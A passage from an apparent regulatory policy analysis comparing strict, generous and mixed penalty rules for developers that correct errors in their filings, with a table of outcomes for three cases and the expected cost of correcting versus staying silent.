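A mixed rule does better in all three cases. It would keep the strict rule's 21-day deadline, but count only from when somebody who prepares the filings knew of the error or a message reached the internal channel. A developer that changed its method would face no penalty if it calculated one quarter with both methods and showed that the old figure followed the old method. A developer that missed the deadline but came forward before an inquiry would hand back its gain and pay 25% of the penalty.

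| Case | Strict | Generous | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake, after an earlier chat remark | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| New method, old one never filed | $20 million | Nothing, and the trend is misleading | Nothing, and the regulator sees both figures |
| Error that a manager knew about for three quarters | $20 million | Nothing | $11 million |

The $11 million in the last case is the $6 million gain plus a quarter of $20 million. Correcting is cheaper than silence if the developer thinks its chance of exposure is above 55%, which is plausible once an employee has complained in writing. Correcting still leaves the developer $5 million worse off than if it had never hidden the error. If no employee complains and no examiner asks, the developer keeps the $6 million, as it would under the other two rules.
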